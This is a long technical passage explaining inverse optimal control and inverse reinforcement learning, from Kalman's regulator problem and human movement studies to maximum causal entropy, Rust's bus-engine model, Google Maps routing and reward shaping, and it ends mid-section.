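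The last column shows the same difference when a component changes. Suppose someone adds a constant push to the control, and the control then becomes 1 per cent more effective than expected. The resting position moves by about 2 per cent with k = 1.5 and by about half a per cent with k = 3. An optimal law also tolerates a large loss of gain. The formula requires k to be at least 2a/b, but the system is stable whenever k exceeds a/b, so it stays stable as long as more than half of the gain remains.

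The observer recovers only the ratio q/r, since costs, like rewards, can be rescaled without changing the best law. With more states, even the ratios may be out of reach. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, describes an example that amounts to an object with position y and velocity z, pushed by a force u = −(y + √3·z). For every real number c, this law minimises

∫ (y² + c·yz + z² + u²) dt

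among laws that bring the object to rest at the target. The product yz is half the rate of change of y², so its integral depends only on where the object started. No observation of the control law can reveal c. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to share an optimal law, including in non-linear systems.

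### What happens when the cost can take other forms

Kalman's negative answers apply only to quadratic costs with separate terms for state and control. Brockett (1977), in *Optimal Linear Systems*, kept the linear law and allowed higher even powers. In the one-state example, the cost ∫ (q·x⁴ + r·u⁴) dt gives

q = r·k³·(3k − 4a/b).

The gain now has to be at least 4a/(3b), instead of 2a/b. With a = b = 1, a gain of 1.5 is not optimal for any quadratic cost, but it is optimal for this one when q/r is about 1.69. Fourth powers penalise large inputs more heavily than squares do, so the optimal control can push more gently for longer. With the power 2m, the smallest optimal gain is 2m/(2m − 1) times a/b, which approaches a/b as m grows. So in this one-state system, every stabilising gain is optimal for a cost of some even power.

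Another change removes the condition altogether. Let the cost contain a product of state and control, and consider

∫ (u + kx)² dt = ∫ (k²x² + 2k·xu + u²) dt.

This integral is never negative, and the law u = −kx makes it zero, so the law is optimal whatever k is. The argument works even for u = +x, which drives the example system away from its target at an increasing speed. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved more generally that every linear system whose control depends directly on its current state is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term. If the cost may also contain derivatives of the control, the result extends to sufficiently smooth linear controllers with internal states.

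One can't forbid all products of state and control, because some have a physical meaning. Force times velocity, for example, is mechanical power, which researchers who study movement often include among their candidate costs. But a cost such as (u + kx)² contains the law it is supposed to explain. Kalman's condition is informative because the form of the cost was chosen without reference to k.

### Several controls and non-linear systems

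With several controls, the law must also divide the work among them in a consistent way. Consider a point on a plane, with dx₁/dt = u₁ and dx₂/dt = u₂, and the law

u₁ = −3x₁ − x₂, u₂ = x₁ − 3x₂.

This law pushes the point towards the target and also sideways, so the point spirals in. The sideways push uses effort without bringing the point closer. If the cost doesn't depend on direction, removing the sideways push reduces the squared effort by a tenth at every distance.

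No other choice of Q and R makes the spiral optimal either. The optimal law satisfies RK = BᵀP, and B is the identity matrix here, so RK would have to equal the symmetric matrix P. That would require the two diagonal entries of R to have opposite signs, but both must be positive. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) restates a version of this requirement for tasks of fixed duration, which Jameson and Kreindler found in 1973. *A complete optimally condition in the inverse problem of optimal control* (Fujii and Narazaki, 1984) showed that a complete test for the standard problem with several controls needs a geometric condition as well as the one on the return difference. An engineer who knows K can also search for Q and R numerically by solving linear matrix inequalities, a standard type of convex problem, as *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time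 Linear Systems* (2018) notes.

Moylan and Anderson extended the theory in 1973 to non-linear systems in which the control still enters linearly, as *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts. With one state, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and a cost of the form ∫ (l(x) + u²) dt, Bellman's equation gives

l(x) = u(x)² + 2u(x)f(x)/g(x).

Where the system drifts away from its target, l(x) is non-negative only if the control pushes back at least twice as hard as the drift. This is the requirement k ≥ 2a/b applied at each point. With several states, the observer also has to find a single value function whose slopes account for the control everywhere, which is generally much harder.

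### Fitting a cost to a measured movement

Nobody can write down the control law of a human arm. Researchers only have recordings of particular movements, which vary between repetitions, so they look for a cost under which the recorded movements are nearly optimal. They usually choose candidate costs φ₁, φ₂, …, such as the energy used or the jerkiness of the hand, and look for non-negative weights w₁, w₂, … in the total cost w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ….

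In the bilevel method, an inner program computes the best movement for a given set of weights, starting from the same position as the recorded movement. An outer program measures how far apart the two movements are, adjusts the weights, and runs the inner program again. Researchers usually set one weight to 1 because only the ratios between weights matter. Near-optimal here means that the recorded movement is similar to an optimal one, so the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. The method is slow and can settle on weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

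An alternative avoids computing optimal movements. An optimal movement satisfies certain equations at every moment, known in optimisation as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. One can insert the recorded movement into these equations and choose the weights that come closest to satisfying them. In the one-state example with a = b = 1, they reduce to

du/dt + u = (q/r)·x.

If the recording comes from the law with k = 3, then du/dt = 6x and u = −3x, so the left side is 3x, and setting q/r = 3 satisfies the equation exactly. If it comes from the law with k = 1.5, the left side is −0.75x. The best non-negative choice is then q/r = 0, which leaves an error of 0.75x. The size of this error, called the residual, provides a second exact definition of "near-optimal". The calculation is fast, but it requires differentiating the recorded control, which amplifies any noise in the recording.

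A small residual doesn't guarantee that a movement costs little more than the best one. Bellman's equation can provide that guarantee, and *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (2014) recommends it because satisfying it is sufficient for optimality. Suppose that for some candidate value function the expression inside the brackets is never negative, and that it never exceeds ε along the recorded movement. If the movement lasts T seconds, it then costs at most εT more than the lowest-cost movement of the same duration between the same two states. In the table above, where the costs can be compared directly, the law with k = 1.5 uses 12.5 per cent more squared effort than necessary.

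### Walking to a goal

Obermayer and Muckler had already tried to infer costs from published models of people steering machines by hand. Some of the models did not fit the theory, and the results were inconclusive. Faster computers later made it possible to infer costs from recorded movements.

In 2010 Mombaur and colleagues used a bilevel search to model the paths people take across a room, so that they could make a humanoid robot, HRP-2, walk to a goal in a natural way. *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion* (Maroger, Stasse and Watier, 2021) describes the model, which treats the walker as a point that faces in some direction and can accelerate forwards or sideways, or turn. The cost has five terms: the time taken, the squares of the forward, sideways and turning accelerations, and the squared angle between the direction the walker faces and the direction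 of the goal. The last term makes the path to a goal differ from the path back, as it usually does for people.

Maroger and colleagues refitted these weights to 10 people. Each person walked to a table from 10 starting points, facing in each of four directions, which gave 400 recordings. Dividing each set of weights by its weight on time makes the two sets easier to compare.

| Term in the cost | Mombaur and colleagues | Maroger and colleagues |
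|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 1 |
| Forward acceleration | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.7 | almost 0 |
| Not facing the goal | 5.2 | 1.3 |

In the second study, the weights penalise sidestepping heavily and sharp turns hardly at all. Part of the difference between the studies may come from the set-up, because Maroger and colleagues replaced the requirement to stop exactly at the goal with a penalty for missing it. Statistical tests also found significant differences between walkers, and a typical recording was 11 centimetres away from the average path for the same route. With so much variation, it would be unwise to treat either set of weights as a measurement of what walkers care about.

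A later paper, *Generation of human walking paths*, reports that simpler costs reproduce recorded paths significantly better than earlier ones, including Mombaur's. It attributes part of the improvement to describing the path by distance instead of time.

### Reaching for a bar

Researchers had proposed many costs for arm movements, all of which fitted the data well. For a hand movement between two points, minimising the jerkiness of the hand and minimising changes in joint torque predict similar paths. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, designed a task in which the predictions differ. Twenty seated people looked at a long vertical bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip, choosing for themselves where on the bar to touch. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting postures, 2,000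 in all. This free choice of end point makes it easier to tell the costs apart, much as budgets that cross make it easier to detect inconsistent shoppers.

People aimed for preferred regions of the bar rather than spreading their touches over all of it, and these regions depended on the starting posture. Berret and colleagues then ran a bilevel search for the weights on eight candidate costs, fitting one set of weights per person to all five postures. This required solving roughly 10,000 optimal control problems. The best fit combined the mechanical work done by the joints with the squared acceleration of the joint angles, and it reproduced the movements better than any of the eight costs alone.

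A combination can always fit at least as well as its parts, because the search can set any weight to zero. It is more telling that one combination did well across five postures. A follow-up study of reaching, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016), gives less support to the energy term. The combined cost predicted the hand's path with an average error of 5.5 centimetres, while a cost based only on the smoothness of the movement had an error of 6.2 centimetres, which was not significantly worse. Costs based on forces or energy alone had much larger errors of 11.4 and 15.5 centimetres.

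### Costs that change during the movement

People may care about different things at different stages of a reach, such as speed at first and accuracy near the end. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on two of Berret's participants, using a faster algorithm and letting the weights on seven candidate costs change between phases of the movement. With one set of weights per posture, the predicted joint angles were off by an average of 10.4 degrees. The error fell to 6.4 degrees with six phases and 5.6 with eight.

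Eight phases have 56 weights instead of 7, so a closer fit is expected, and a better test is the error on movements the algorithm hasn't seen. That error was about 8 degrees, both on new trials by the same person and on trials by the other person. This is higher than the error on the training data, which suggests some overfitting, but still lower than the error of the single set of weights on the trials used to fit it.

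The same team then looked for a cost that everyone shares. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used data from 15 of the participants and let the weights change as often as every two time steps. The average errors over the five postures were as follows.

| How the weights were fitted | Number of costs | Error in joint angles |
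|---|---|---|
| Separately for each person and posture | 75 | 9.7° |
| Separately for each person | 15 | 12.5° |
| Once for everyone | 1 | 12.5° |
| Berret's fixed weights | | 15.7° |

Giving each person a separate cost made almost no difference, which is good evidence that people reach in similar ways. Giving each posture its own cost did help, so the shared cost misses something about how people adapt to where the arm starts. Mehrdad and colleagues report that the shared cost reduces the error by 27 per cent compared with the fixed weights. That figure is based on an overall error of 11.17 degrees, which appears to be a copying mistake because it repeats the result for a single posture from the first row's analysis. The results for all five postures imply a reduction of about 20 per cent, most of which comes from two postures. In the other three, the shared cost is only slightly better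 than the fixed weights.

The comparison with Berret's weights also doesn't isolate the effect of letting the weights change, because the algorithm and the measure of fit differed too. The 2025 study is stronger evidence of that effect because it compared one phase with eight using the same algorithm.

The fitted weights differ from Berret's, even though they come from the same experiment. Joint acceleration dominates, especially at the start and end of the movement, with a smaller contribution from torque smoothness. Mechanical work, one of the two main terms in 2011, is no longer prominent. Changing the method and letting the weights vary changed which costs appeared to matter.

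The weights also depend on which candidate costs a study includes, and researchers are still proposing new ones. Katayama (2025), in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, proposes that the arm minimises changes in muscle stress. *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement* (2026) argues that no single cost is enough for fast movements, and combines time, energy and smoothness. The reaching studies included neither muscle stress nor movement time as a candidate, so they could not have given either any weight.

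## How does inverse reinforcement learning find a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the search for cost functions from arms and aircraft to Markov decision processes. The observer usually knows everything about the process except the reward. Researchers call the agent "the expert", although some methods also work when the agent performs badly.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Suppose the observer knows which action the expert takes in every state, and assumes that the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Let Pπ be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and Pₐ the table for an agent that always takes action a. Each row gives the chances of moving from one state to each possible next state. The expert's values satisfy

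V = R + γPπV, and therefore V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix.

By Bellman's equation, the policy is optimal exactly when the expert's action has the highest Q in every state. In any one state, all actions share the same immediate reward R(s), so only the expected value of the next state matters. The condition becomes PπV ≥ PₐV, and substituting the formula for V gives

(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

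Ng and Russell proved this result in 2000, and *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates it in this form. The inequalities compare the expert's policy only with one-step departures from it, but this is enough to show that the policy is optimal. If no one-step departure helps, V satisfies Bellman's equation, whose only solution is the highest achievable value.

Consider an agent that can stay or move at each step between two states, A and B. From A the expert goes to B, and in B it stays. With a discount factor of 0.9, its values are

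V(B) = R_B + 0.9R_B + 0.81R_B + … = 10R_B

V(A) = R_A + 0.9 × 10R_B = R_A + 9R_B.

Moving from A to B and staying in B are both optimal if V(B) ≥ V(A). Since V(B) − V(A) = R_B − R_A, this condition is equivalent to R_B ≥ R_A. From the expert's whole policy, we can therefore infer only that B is at least as rewarding as A.

Some policies reveal less about the reward. If the expert always moved from A to B and from B back to A, the inequalities would require both V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(A) ≥ V(B). Only rewards with R_A = R_B would satisfy both, and such rewards make every policy optimal.

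### Picking one reward by its margin

To select one reward, Ng and Russell looked for one under which the expert's action clearly beats the next best. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state their linear program. It maximises

Σₛ (the smallest gap in state s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to the inequalities and to a cap on the size of each reward. The gap for an action is the left side of its inequality. The second term is a penalty that favours small rewards.

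In the two-state example with a cap of 1, the program maximises 2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|). The solution is R_A = −1 and R_B = 1 for any λ below 2, and both rewards are zero for any λ above 2. The value of −1 comes from the margin and the cap. The expert's behaviour doesn't show that A is unpleasant, since rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, or 5 and 6, explain it equally well.

The penalty is more useful for states whose reward doesn't affect the agent's choices. Suppose the agent can't reach a third state C from A or B, and every action in C leads to A. No choice depends on R_C, so the penalty sets it to zero.

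If the observer estimates the transition probabilities from data, small errors can reverse a narrow gap. The program may then return a reward under which the expert's policy isn't optimal for the true probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio instead require every gap to be at least 1 and choose the reward with the smallest total size. They prove that, with enough observations, this reward makes the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. Their bound is very conservative. For the two-state example, with each state coming up half the time, it requires about 27 million observations for 95 per cent confidence.

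A later method, maximum margin planning, requires the expert's behaviour to beat alternatives by a larger margin the more they differ from it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes margin methods as highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the others. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that often no reward is clearly better, because people behave imperfectly and the model leaves out things they care about. If a driver sometimes turns left and sometimes right in the same state, no reward can make each turn strictly better than the other.

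### Matching what the expert achieves

Highway driving has far too many states for a separate reward in each. Abbeel and Ng describe a state by k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s) with unknown weights w. The value of a policy is then

w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

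The list μ(π) contains the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. If two policies have totals within a distance ε of each other, the values of the policies differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values add up to 1 or less. A learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert by matching the expert's totals, without knowing the weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works as follows.

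1. Start with any policy and compute its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the learner mixes the policies on the list. At the start of each trip it picks one at random, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to the expert's.

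The algorithm can match an expert's performance even if the weights it finds tell us nothing useful about the expert. Suppose the expert starts in A and tosses a coin once. On heads it stays in A for ever, and on tails it goes to B and stays there. The two features are "in A" and "in B". Staying gives feature totals of (10, 0) and going gives (1, 9), so the expert averages (5.5, 4.5). If the algorithm starts with the policy of staying, it finds weights that favour B, adds the policy of going, and stops. An equal mixture of the two policies has the same average totals as the expert, so it gets the same average reward under any weights. But an optimal agent using the weights the algorithm found would go to B every time, unlike the expert.

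The guarantee doesn't require the expert to be optimal, so the copy can be as bad as the expert. If only time in B has value, both earn 4.5 when they could have earned 9. The guarantee also applies only to the process in which the learner matched the expert's totals, and it weakens if the features leave out something that affects the true reward.

An advantage of this method is that the number of trips the learner must watch depends on the number of features, not the number of states. For two features and a discount factor of 0.9, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 1,750 trips for the copy to come within 1 of the expert's value with 95 per cent confidence.

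### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 to report a probability for every possible reward instead of selecting one. The observer starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward R is before seeing any behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the rule for updating it:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × the product of P(a | s, R) over all observed choices,

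where P(a | s, R) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), and Q comes from the ordinary Bellman equation for R. This is the softmax rule, interpreted as a model of error.

Suppose the observer considers three pairs of rewards (R_A, R_B) equally plausible at first: (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). With σ = 1, an agent in A moves to B with probability 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29 respectively. After seeing five trips that begin with a move from A to B, the observer gives the three pairs probabilities of 84.5, 14.5 and 0.9 per cent.

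More data will not necessarily single out one reward. The pairs (0, 1) and (5, 6) assign the same probability to every choice, so no data can change their relative odds from those in the prior. A prior can also explain the margin method's answer. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir derived Ng and Russell's reward as the most probable one under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero.

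Rewards can take infinitely many values, so in practice a program explores them by a random walk. It changes the current reward slightly, solves the process again, and uses the new probability to decide whether to keep the change. The method is slow because it has to solve the process at every step.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues start from feature matching. Many policies and mixtures can match the expert's feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng give no reason to prefer one over another. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random one, because any other would show preferences that the totals don't support. They measure randomness by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely.

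The version that researchers now use, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. In their tutorial, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. The problem is to maximise

E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] subject to μ(π) = μ_E,

where μ_E lists the expert's totals. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. With multipliers θ, one for each feature, the quantity to maximise becomes

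E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ] − θ·μ_E.

For fixed θ, the last term is a constant. The rest is the value of an ordinary decision process with the reward θ·φ and a bonus for randomness. The multipliers are therefore the weights of the reward.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, solves this process one state at a time. The agent chooses probabilities q(a) that add up to 1 and maximise Σ q(a)Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a). At the best choice, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(s, a) − log q(a) must be the same for every action. Each q(a) is therefore proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is the softmax rule with σ = 1. Multiplying the bonus by σ gives the general rule, together with the adjusted or "soft" Bellman equation:

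V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Randomness in the expert's choices lets the observer measure the size of a preference as well as its direction. Suppose the expert goes from A to B with probability 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1. Under the softmax rule, the odds of 9 to 1 equal exp(ΔQ/σ), where ΔQ is the difference between the two action values, so ΔQ is σ·ln 9, or about 2.2σ. If rewards depend only on the state, ΔQ is also 0.9(R_B − R_A), so R_B exceeds R_A by about 2.44σ. With these rewards, the expert should stay in B 90 per cent of the time, which the observer can check.

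The observer now has an equation where Ng and Russell had an inequality. But the observer still learns the gap only as a multiple of σ, because doubling σ and both rewards leaves every probability unchanged. If the expert goes to B every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

### The gradient and the two passes

It remains to find θ. Set σ = 1 again. The softmax rule then gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If one adds this up over the expert's recorded choices, discounting later steps, the values of the intermediate states cancel on average. What remains is

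L(θ) = θ·μ_E − V(s₀),

the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's choices. Raising one weight slightly raises V(s₀) by the expected total of that feature under the current policy. The policy changes too, but this has no first-order effect because the policy was already the best one for the old weights. Therefore

gradient of L = μ_E − μ(π).

A feature's weight should rise if the expert accumulates more of that feature than the model predicts, and fall if the expert accumulates less. At the maximum of L, the expert's total for each feature equals the model's prediction, which is the original constraint. The weights that make the expert's choices most likely are therefore the Lagrange multipliers of the entropy problem. When the reward is linear in the features, L has no local maxima below its global maximum, so the search can't get stuck at one.

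The algorithm repeats three steps. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, which gives a policy. A forward pass follows that policy's probabilities from the initial state to find the expected totals. The algorithm then moves the weights along the gradient.

For example, suppose the only feature is "in B", with weight θ, and the expert starts in A and chooses B with probability 0.9 at every step. The expert's discounted total for this feature is 8.1. At θ = 0, the model gives A and B equal probability and predicts a total of 4.5, so the gradient is 3.6. If each update adds half the gradient to θ, θ moves from 0 to 1.8, 2.09 and 2.24, and approaches 2.44.

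### Why the details of the entropy matter

The 2008 version of the method maximised the entropy of whole paths, including the randomness of the world. Rawat and Rust note that this makes the model risk-seeking. For example, the driver chooses between a ring road that takes 18 minutes and a short cut that takes 5 or 37 minutes with equal chances. Without discounting, the short cut takes 21 minutes on average. The 2008 model averages exp(−minutes/σ) over the possible outcomes, and the 5-minute outcome dominates this average. With σ = 5 minutes, the model predicts that the driver takes the short cut 87 per cent of the time. Maximum causal entropy averages the minutes first and predicts 35 per cent. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome.

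The entropy and Bayesian methods use the same softmax rule but compute Q differently. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two places. One has its own road from the start, and the other two share a road before they split. Under the Bayesian model, the driver is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, so the routes have probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Under the entropy model, the fork ahead raises the value of the shared road by σ ln 2, which makes the driver twice as likely to take it, so each route has a probability of one third.

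Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect because they think equally good routes should be equally likely. This is less convincing when the two routes that share a road differ only in the last block. Most drivers would probably think of those as one route, so the Bayesian prediction would be closer to what drivers choose.

### The same formulas from discrete choice

Economists derived the soft Bellman equation differently. In Rust's model, a shock ε(a) that the observer never sees adds to the reward of each action at each step. The agent sees the shocks before choosing and takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

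Rust assumed independent shocks with a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)), apart from a shift that makes the average zero. The chance that every Q(s, a) + ε(a) is below x is the product of the separate chances,

exp( −exp(−x/σ) × Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ).

The maximum also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). The agent's expected value before it sees the shocks therefore equals V(s) from the entropy method. A tiny increase in Q(s, a) raises the maximum by the same amount if the agent chooses a, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The slope of V(s) with respect to Q(s, a) is therefore the probability of choosing a, and differentiating the formula for V(s) shows that this probability follows the softmax rule.

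Kang proves that the two models produce the same distribution of observable behaviour, so nobody can tell from choice data whether an agent has hidden reasons or a taste for randomness. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person should have such a taste. They mention a third derivation, by Matějka and McKay, in which the softmax rule arises for a single choice because learning about the options takes effort.

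The interpretation matters when someone uses V to measure benefits. Suppose only one road joins two junctions and the city builds a second, identical one. The formula raises the value of the trip by σ ln 2. If the shocks are real, the driver benefits, since on any given day one of the two roads may suit her better, but if the randomness is error, the second road is worth nothing to her.

### What "near-optimal" means in each method

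| Method | Standard the behaviour has to meet |
|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | The expert is exactly optimal, and the chosen reward makes its lead over other actions large |
| Feature matching | The copy does nearly as well as the expert, who may be far from optimal |
| Bayesian | The expert makes mistakes, and costlier mistakes are less likely; its Q takes no account of later mistakes |
| Maximum causal entropy | The expert is exactly optimal for the reward plus a bonus for randomness |
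| Discrete choice | The expert is exactly optimal for the reward plus shocks that only it can see |

The same record can therefore imply different losses. Under the Bayesian model, the expert who picks B 90 per cent of the time makes a mistake at one step in ten and loses 2.2σ each time, an average of 0.22σ per step. The discrete choice model implies no loss.

### Bus engines, taxis and Google Maps

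Rust's study of Harold Zurcher's engine replacements appeared thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, and the actions each month are to keep the engine or replace it. Rawat and Rust describe the algorithm, called the nested fixed point. An outer loop tries values for the maintenance and replacement costs. For each set of costs, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, which gives a probability of replacement at every mileage. The outer loop then adjusts the costs to make Zurcher's recorded decisions more likely. As in the two-state example, his choices determine the costs only relative to σ. Expressing them in dollars requires outside information, such as the price of an engine.

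Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over twelve weeks, GPS recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The model had 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turn type. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it each trip's start and destination.

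| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Bayesian choice rule, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

In the original paper, the model correctly predicted an average of 78.8 per cent of a route's distance. Rawat and Rust describe this as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths, but only 53 per cent of trips matched the prediction almost completely. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already matches 72 per cent of the distance, so the learned reward adds about six percentage points.

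*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes a far larger project, with 200 million states. It reports a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality", counting a recommendation as correct only if it matches the traveller's route exactly. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative increase of about 16 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from a smaller set of test cities. Both comparisons are with the fastest route adjusted by hand-tuned penalties, for example for U-turns.

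The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of the routes probably reflect Google's earlier recommendations as well as the travellers' own preferences.

Barnes and colleagues also compared several methods on car trips in nine test cities, where the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7 per cent of routes exactly.

| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus a separate reward for each road segment |
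|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer reward, which has 360 million parameters worldwide, adds about five percentage points to the last three methods. Those three differ by less than half a point.

The last method, developed by Barnes and colleagues, applies the entropy model to the next H turns and assumes that the driver takes the best route from there. It reduces to a margin method when H = 0, to the Bayesian method when H = 1, and to maximum entropy when H is unlimited. A horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh many routes for the next stretch and approximate the rest. If so, both sides of the argument about the three routes would be partly right.

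A reward with a parameter for every road segment can predict well without describing anyone's tastes. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the error. That reward reflects travellers' knowledge that the road is open rather than a taste for driving on it.

### Methods that need no model of the transitions

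All the methods so far use the transition probabilities, and most need them to solve the decision process repeatedly. These probabilities are easy to supply for roads, but often nobody can write them down. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues examined how readers of serialised fiction decide after each episode whether to continue. The state includes the text of the episode, so a model of the transitions would have to predict the text of the next one. Lee and colleagues avoided this with an adversarial method, which trains one network to distinguish real behaviour from simulated behaviour and learns the reward in the process.

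Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced for robots in 2016, was an earlier step in this direction. It uses a neural network for the reward and replaces the forward pass with sampled movements, weighted to correct for the imperfect policy that produced them.

In 1993 the economists Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving the process for every proposed reward. They first estimate how often people take each action in each state. Differences in Q then follow from these frequencies, as σ ln 9 followed from odds of 9 to 1. If the reward is linear in its features, they need to compute the expected future totals of the features only once, under the observed behaviour.

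Hotz and Miller still needed transition probabilities to compute those totals. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, learn the totals from the recorded transitions using temporal differences, a standard reinforcement learning technique. The expected total from now on must equal the current features plus γ times the expected total from the next step. Their method adjusts its estimates until this holds on average across the data, then corrects for errors in the first stage. It is less precise than Rust's approach if the observer knows the right formula for the transitions. They argue that it does better when the transitions would need a complicated model.

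A further problem, which neural networks make more serious, is that the data contain only one next state for each recorded action, while Bellman's equation uses the average over all possible next states. If a program minimises the squared difference between Q and the value computed from that one state, it minimises the true squared error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. For the short cut, where the next stretch is worth −36 or −4, this extra term is 0.81 × 256, or about 207, even if Q is exactly right. The program can reduce the term by giving a jam and a clear road values that are closer together than they should be.

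Kang and colleagues (2025) remove this bias with an algorithm called GLADIUS. One network estimates Q and a second estimates the expected value of the next state. The algorithm uses the second network to estimate the extra term and subtract it. The reward is then Q minus γ times the second network's estimate. According to Rawat and Rust, the algorithm provably converges if the two networks can represent the true functions and the observer knows the reward of one action in every state.

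These methods do without transition probabilities only while fitting the reward. To predict where the driver will go after a bridge closes, the observer must still specify how the closure changes the transitions.

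## How far does behaviour pin the reward down?

In the two-state example, adding the same number to the rewards of A and B doesn't affect any prediction an observer might want to make. Other changes to a reward leave the agent's behaviour the same in its current environment but lead to different predictions once the environment changes. An observer can't tell these rewards apart, even with unlimited data on one agent in one environment.

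### Potential shaping

Let h be any function that gives each state a number. Potential shaping replaces the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. At each step the agent gains γh for the state it enters and pays h for the state it leaves. After discounting, the gain on entering a state equals the payment on leaving it one step later, so along any path everything cancels except −h(s₀), for the starting state. Every policy's total from that state changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

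In this example, the reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, with γ = 0.9, h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 2. The agent presses a red button to stay or a green button to move.

| State | Button | Leads to | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | green | B | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | red | B | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | green | A | 1 | −1 |

Under either reward, an optimal agent goes to B and stays there. The value of A stays at 9, and the value of B falls by h(B), from 10 to 8.

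The same holds for softmax choice. Kang proves it by checking that subtracting h(s) from every Q(s, a) solves the soft Bellman equation for the shaped reward. If every action value in a state falls by h(s), then so does V(s). Substituting V − h for V in that equation gives

r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s) + γ E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s),

as required. The equation has only one solution, so these are the new action values. Subtracting the same number from every action value in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

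### Why no other rewards fit

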